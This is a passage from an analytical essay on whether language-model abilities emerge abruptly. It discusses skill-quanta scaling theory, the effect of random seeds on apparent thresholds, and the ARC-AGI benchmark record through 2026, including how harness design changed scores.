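where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each token depends on one skill, and that learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills still does badly on tokens that need the others, so its avoidable loss is proportional to

Σ k^−(α+1) for all k > n ≈ n^−α / α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the size of the model. The loss then follows a smooth scaling law with exponent α, even though each skill arrives in one step, because each new skill is rarer than the last and barely lowers the average loss.

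Michaud and colleagues built 500 small tasks with frequencies of this kind to show that the idea could work. Each task was to say whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. The network's loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The results for language models were less clear. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens fell at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these other tokens depends on several skills at once, much as a person's height depends on many genes. They may be right, but enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so a smooth curve for one token can't confirm that the steps exist. The losses on individual tokens also didn't form two clusters, as they would if each token depended on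 one skill that a model had or lacked.

Researchers have kept using the idea, with some corrections. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes discrete skills, but reports that Michaud's model predicts the effect of model size well and usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to explain why bigger networks gain less when text is limited, since rereading the same text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), researchers have also found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

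### Breakthroughs that the average hides

A better test of the idea is to look for the steps themselves. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this by splitting the loss up in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they also separated the effects of different directions of change in the network's weights. To a first approximation, the change in an example's loss between two training steps is

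Σ (slope of the loss along direction b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

added up over all directions *b*. The researchers used a slightly more accurate version, then grouped together the examples that improved at similar times along the same direction.

In a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the answers by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the digits that required carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the digits required carrying, about the same as in a random mixture of digits with and without carries. Grouping the answers by direction as well produced one group that was 97% carries.

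They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. The groups they found were mostly grammatical, such as predictions of "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. For some groups, moving the weights in a direction that improved predictions for one kind of noun phrase made predictions for a similar kind slightly worse.

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete category, which the model either knows or doesn't, with little middle ground. The result on sums with carrying is good evidence that their method finds something real that the average hides. I'm less convinced that there is little middle ground, because they locate a breakthrough where the loss curve accelerates most, and almost every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. The model's actual loss on the sums with carrying also fell fairly smoothly. A sudden change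 along one direction can be one of many contributions to an ability that improves gradually.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

In every training run, a number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the random order of the examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how much of the dispute about emergence comes from ignoring the effect of the seed.

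Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. Models of the same size differed only in their seeds, yet at many sizes they fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't.

That makes it easy to get any kind of graph. The researchers did the same with a counting task and 250 seeds, and found one seed whose scores jumped as the models grew and another whose scores rose in nearly a straight line. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Someone who trains one model of each size has about a 54% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. This pattern would look like a threshold even though the chance of success rises steadily, and repeating the experiment might put the apparent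 threshold at a different size.

This is close to what Zhao and colleagues found for addition. The most common score jumped at a certain model size. But the average score among models that got more than 20% right rose gradually, and so did the share of models that passed that threshold, apart from one sharp rise between two and three layers.

Exact-match scoring can create a jump by itself, so they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two groups remained, but they were less distinct for counting, where the failing models were more spread out.

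Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. The smallest models never succeeded, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly once a model had three layers or two attention heads per layer. They call this the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeeded. I wouldn't put too much weight on the exact number of layers, since their appendix lists two-layer models among those whose runs split most clearly into two groups. Also, if none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. But the broader result seems plausible, especially since one-layer models failed to count longer sequences however wide they were, despite counting almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on.

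### Larger language models, and what their clusters mean

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of models with public weights. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For the half-billion-parameter model, they made 80 reinitialised versions for each mixture.

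| Share of MMLU in the training text | Results of the 80 models |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Most score close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All score around 25% or more |

In the 10% mixture, the two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a dip test for separate clusters gave p < 0.001. In the 5% mixture, the groups were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. The distribution of the models' loss on their general training text had a single smooth peak, so the clusters weren't just the result of some runs going badly overall. Every model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the 10% mixture scored around 25% or more.

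However, the gap between the two groups is poor evidence that understanding of the exam's subjects comes all at once, because it largely separates models that have learned the answer format from models that haven't. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 0% hasn't learned to answer with one of the letters. Some models in the higher group had also recovered some of their earlier knowledge.

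An experiment on grammar is closer to that question. The researchers trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. In English, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, so the experiment tested which rule each model had adopted. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each applied one rule consistently.

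With three layers, most models scored around 70%. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that small models lack the capacity to learn either rule properly. Intermediate cases are therefore possible, though on the same task they seem to largely disappear as models grow. This is in tension with the paper's general claim that each model firmly knows or doesn't know a concept.

### Why both sides of the dispute need correcting

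In these experiments, two models of the same size could differ greatly even in their loss. The jumps therefore remained under a continuous metric, contrary to what people who think that emergence is a mirage expect. A forecast that extends one smooth curve can be badly wrong about the next model. To avoid this, forecasters would have to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run does.

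The size at which a score jumps can be larger than the ability requires, though people who think that abilities appear at a particular scale often treat the two as the same. Some smaller models had learned to add longer numbers with a luckier seed. The tables of emergent abilities from 2022 mostly record single runs, so the sizes in them could be well above the minimum.

Variation between runs can even make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the researchers widened the networks. The successful runs improved steadily with width, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Wu and Lo explain curves of this shape by accuracy on easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions, which may still be right for the tests they studied.

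It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. The clearest results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and the tests of addition and counting used sequences longer than any in training, where results tend to vary most. The 80 Qwen models shared almost all their pretrained weights, so they were relearning something after damage to their final layers rather than learning it for the first time. That could make them more alike than 80 separately trained models, or it could create a split that ordinary training wouldn't. Settling the question for GPT-3's five-digit sums would require training a model with 175 billion parameters many times.

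## Predicted boundaries and the record from 2019 to 2026

In 2022, researchers listed emergent abilities, mostly noticing the jumps after they had the scores. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had drawn a boundary in advance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he published a set of puzzles called ARC and wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach them. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which has released two harder versions. The ARC record is therefore a rare chance to compare a predicted boundary with what happened.

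### Efficiency at learning

Chollet thinks skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or hand-written rules. A chess program can beat everyone alive and be useless at draughts. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

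Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that a learner can't get from the shortest solution to the practice problems. If the adequate solution takes 100 bits to write down and the practice solution supplies 90 of them, the difficulty is 0.1. A high score on familiar tasks therefore earns little credit. No general method finds the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, and the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

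It is also a formula for intelligence, which isn't the same as understanding. An engineer who can no longer form new memories may understand bridges as well as ever. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that even the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC, invented for illustration. The letters are colours and the dots are empty cells.

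```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
R . B    . . .     . B .    . . .     G . R
. . . →  . . .     . B . →  . B .     G . .  →  ?
. G .    R G B     R . .    R B .     . B .
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the answer has G B R in the bottom row and a second G above the first. Example 1 also fits the rule "write each column's colour in the bottom row and erase the rest", but Example 2 does not. Real ARC puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, usually with two to six examples, and each puzzle has a different rule.

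Chollet expected language models to fail because he thought they store a huge number of small procedures and retrieve whichever fits the prompt. If none fits, the model has to build a new one from a few examples, and in his view training on more text doesn't teach it to do that. ARC Prize later summarized the prediction as "Scale is not enough" on its page for the second version of the benchmark.

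### What happened

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3-preview, a reasoning model | 75% to 88% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| | End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's software | 54% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
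| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first big rise came with models that had learned to write a long chain of thought, so both training and computation at answer time had changed. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), puts the cost of running o3-preview at $200 a puzzle for a score of 75% and more than $1,000 a puzzle for 88%. The model had also trained on most of ARC's public training puzzles. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for about 49 cents a puzzle, roughly 400 times less. Reaching 75% evidently didn't require spending $200 a puzzle, although prices also depend on hardware and discounts.

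Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a very different system with about the same score. It is a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. Cognizant reports that the same system scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. So you can infer little from a score of 75% on ARC-AGI-1 about how a system got it or what else it can do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

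Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also depended on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model at the end of 2025 scored 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle, while Poetiq's system, which uses Gemini 3 Pro to improve its solutions over several rounds, scored 54% for $30 a puzzle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. This is far below the 90.4% that Opus 5 reached, but in 2025 it would have been competitive with some of the better contest entries.

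In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* still cited neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC as an expected result of architectures that don't guarantee systematicity. By July, that difficulty had largely disappeared on the first two versions of ARC. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about guarantees can still hold without that evidence. It is hard to say whether any of the rises in scores required a new design, since the companies don't publish their architectures in full. But nobody has shown that they had to abandon neural networks, and the Cognizant model is a transformer.

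### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize found that people could solve all the games, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% then, and a revision in April raised its score to 0.50%.

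People and machines can both finish a game and still get very different scores, because the test rewards efficiency. Each level that an AI system completes earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, with more weight on later levels. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is quite demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who needed about 1.44 times as many actions as the baseline on every level would get that score. So 100% is not what an ordinary person scores, even though people can solve every game.

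Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely fast, but they passed through intermediate values. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models and 30.2% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7%. These models come from two companies and aren't a single series, but their scores fill much of the range that a boundary without intermediate cases would leave empty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a "step-function change", which describes the size of the improvement better than the pattern of scores leading up to it.

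Training aimed at this kind of game may explain part of the rise. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder points out that the company could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the actual ones. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well on games with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on games that combined rules in less familiar ways. The benchmark's creator, Guanghan Ning, says this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

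ARC Prize had also predicted that efficiency would keep separating people from AI, with even a model that solved a game needing far more exploration than people. Astra instead used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says frontier models show a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that has worked out a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

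That would hint at a boundary within a single game, but the published graph can't confirm it because it shows only the levels Astra completed. To check, you would have to follow many attempts at the same levels, including the failures, and see whether players ever have a useful but partial grasp of the rules. A level with one hidden rule and a short solution may also produce a binary pattern because it leaves little room for partial understanding.

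### Which system scored 99.9%?

A harness is the software that shows the game to a model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets every model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of long conversations to make them fit. The same Astra model did far better with the adapter than with the Standard harness.

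| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning and the adapter than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, more reasoning didn't consistently help, and the "none" setting scored twice as high as "low". TNW also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

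OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

Both harnesses use the same weights, so the difference in scores can't come from what the model learned in training. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether the trained network can work out unfamiliar games, and 62.7% probably understates its competence, since a person whose thoughts vanished after each move would also do worse. The 62.7% score is the relevant measure of how well a model manages its own memory with minimal help. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under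 those conditions.

Some harnesses raise scores in ways that are little evidence of the model's own ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness with as much human intelligence built in as possible, and 5.2% for OpenClaw, which ARC Prize adapted for the games and gave memory and code tools. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The knowledge of the familiar game was apparently in the harness.

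Chollet applies much the same rule. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Astra's adapter meets these conditions. Another setup, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would patrol. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

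### A steady index made of uneven scores

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and progress on it looks much smoother than on ARC-AGI-3. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the index kept rising at about that rate while scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to 62.7%.

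Both can be true because the index treats the score on each benchmark as a logistic function of the model's capability. If scores on a benchmark rise from 10% to 90% over five points of capability, models improving by a steady 15 points a year will cross that range in four months.

An average would also hide a jump in one ability, just as a smooth average loss can hide skills that a model learns suddenly. If a model went from 0% to 100% on one of 40 benchmarks, its average would rise by only 2.5 points. The index is more complicated than an average, but it also combines many abilities into one number, so its smoothness is weak evidence against boundaries in particular abilities. The change of slope in 2024 is weak evidence for a boundary, because progress got faster but models from before and after the change fit on the same scale.

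### What the sceptics say is missing

Chollet's current position is close to ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This condition is hard to check, because somebody might always think of such a task later.

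Yann LeCun still thinks that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. Besides arguing that their errors compound, he says they lack a model of the physical world for planning. His favourite comparison is with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. If a model trained mainly on text learned an unfamiliar physical task that quickly, it would be strong evidence against his view. Success in a game played on a grid of coloured squares is weaker evidence, though Astra did have to work out how its actions would change the game.

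Gary Marcus argues that reliable AI needs structured symbols and rules as well as learned patterns. In 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to master the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours. The bet is about the pace of progress, and losing it wouldn't settle his argument about design, because he counts a neural network that runs code as partly symbolic.

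Astra makes that argument harder to judge. In the Standard harness it had no code interpreter, but it invented a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus could say it succeeded because it used symbols, and his opponents could reply that a neural network came up with them by itself. To separate these views, Marcus would have to say whether written symbols are enough or the machinery that handles them must also be symbolic.

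Melanie Mitchell asks whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason. In 2025, she and her colleagues had people and models explain the rules they used on puzzles similar to ARC's. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. When the models received images, their accuracy dropped sharply, but they often stated the right rule even when they failed to apply it. To meet her standard, a model would need to state the intended rule, apply it and keep doing so when the puzzle changes in ways that don't affect the rule. Nobody has published that test for Astra's games, so her question remains open for them.

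### A failed forecast and a refuted criterion

The forecast that training on more text wouldn't be enough has held up fairly well. GPT-4o scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1 despite being far larger than the models of 2019, and scores rose sharply when developers added reasoning training and more computation at answer time. But reasoning training also uses training computation, so "Scale is not enough" is true only if scale means more of the same kind of training. The broader forecast, that deep learning couldn't approach the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, has failed.

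The failed prediction doesn't refute Chollet's criterion, because it was about what systems would be able to do, not about how to measure intelligence. Refuting the criterion would require a system that acquires skills efficiently but clearly isn't intelligent, or one that is clearly intelligent but doesn't acquire skills efficiently.

ARC may still be a poor way to time progress towards general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that it may instead measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Cognizant's small model supports this objection to ARC-AGI-1, since it was built for those puzzles and nobody claims it can do much else.

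*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also leaves out part of what the 2019 definition counts. It deliberately reduces data, time, computation and risk to a single measure, the number of actions a player takes in a new game. Chollet's formula divides by all the relevant experience a system has had, including its training. Practice on thousands of similar games would increase that experience and lower the generalisation difficulty, but the action count would not include that practice. Astra could therefore learn a new game in half as many moves as a person and still be less intelligent by the original definition. The human testers also brought years of experience, in some cases with video games, and whatever evolution built into their brains, and nobody has measured the full denominator for them or for Astra.
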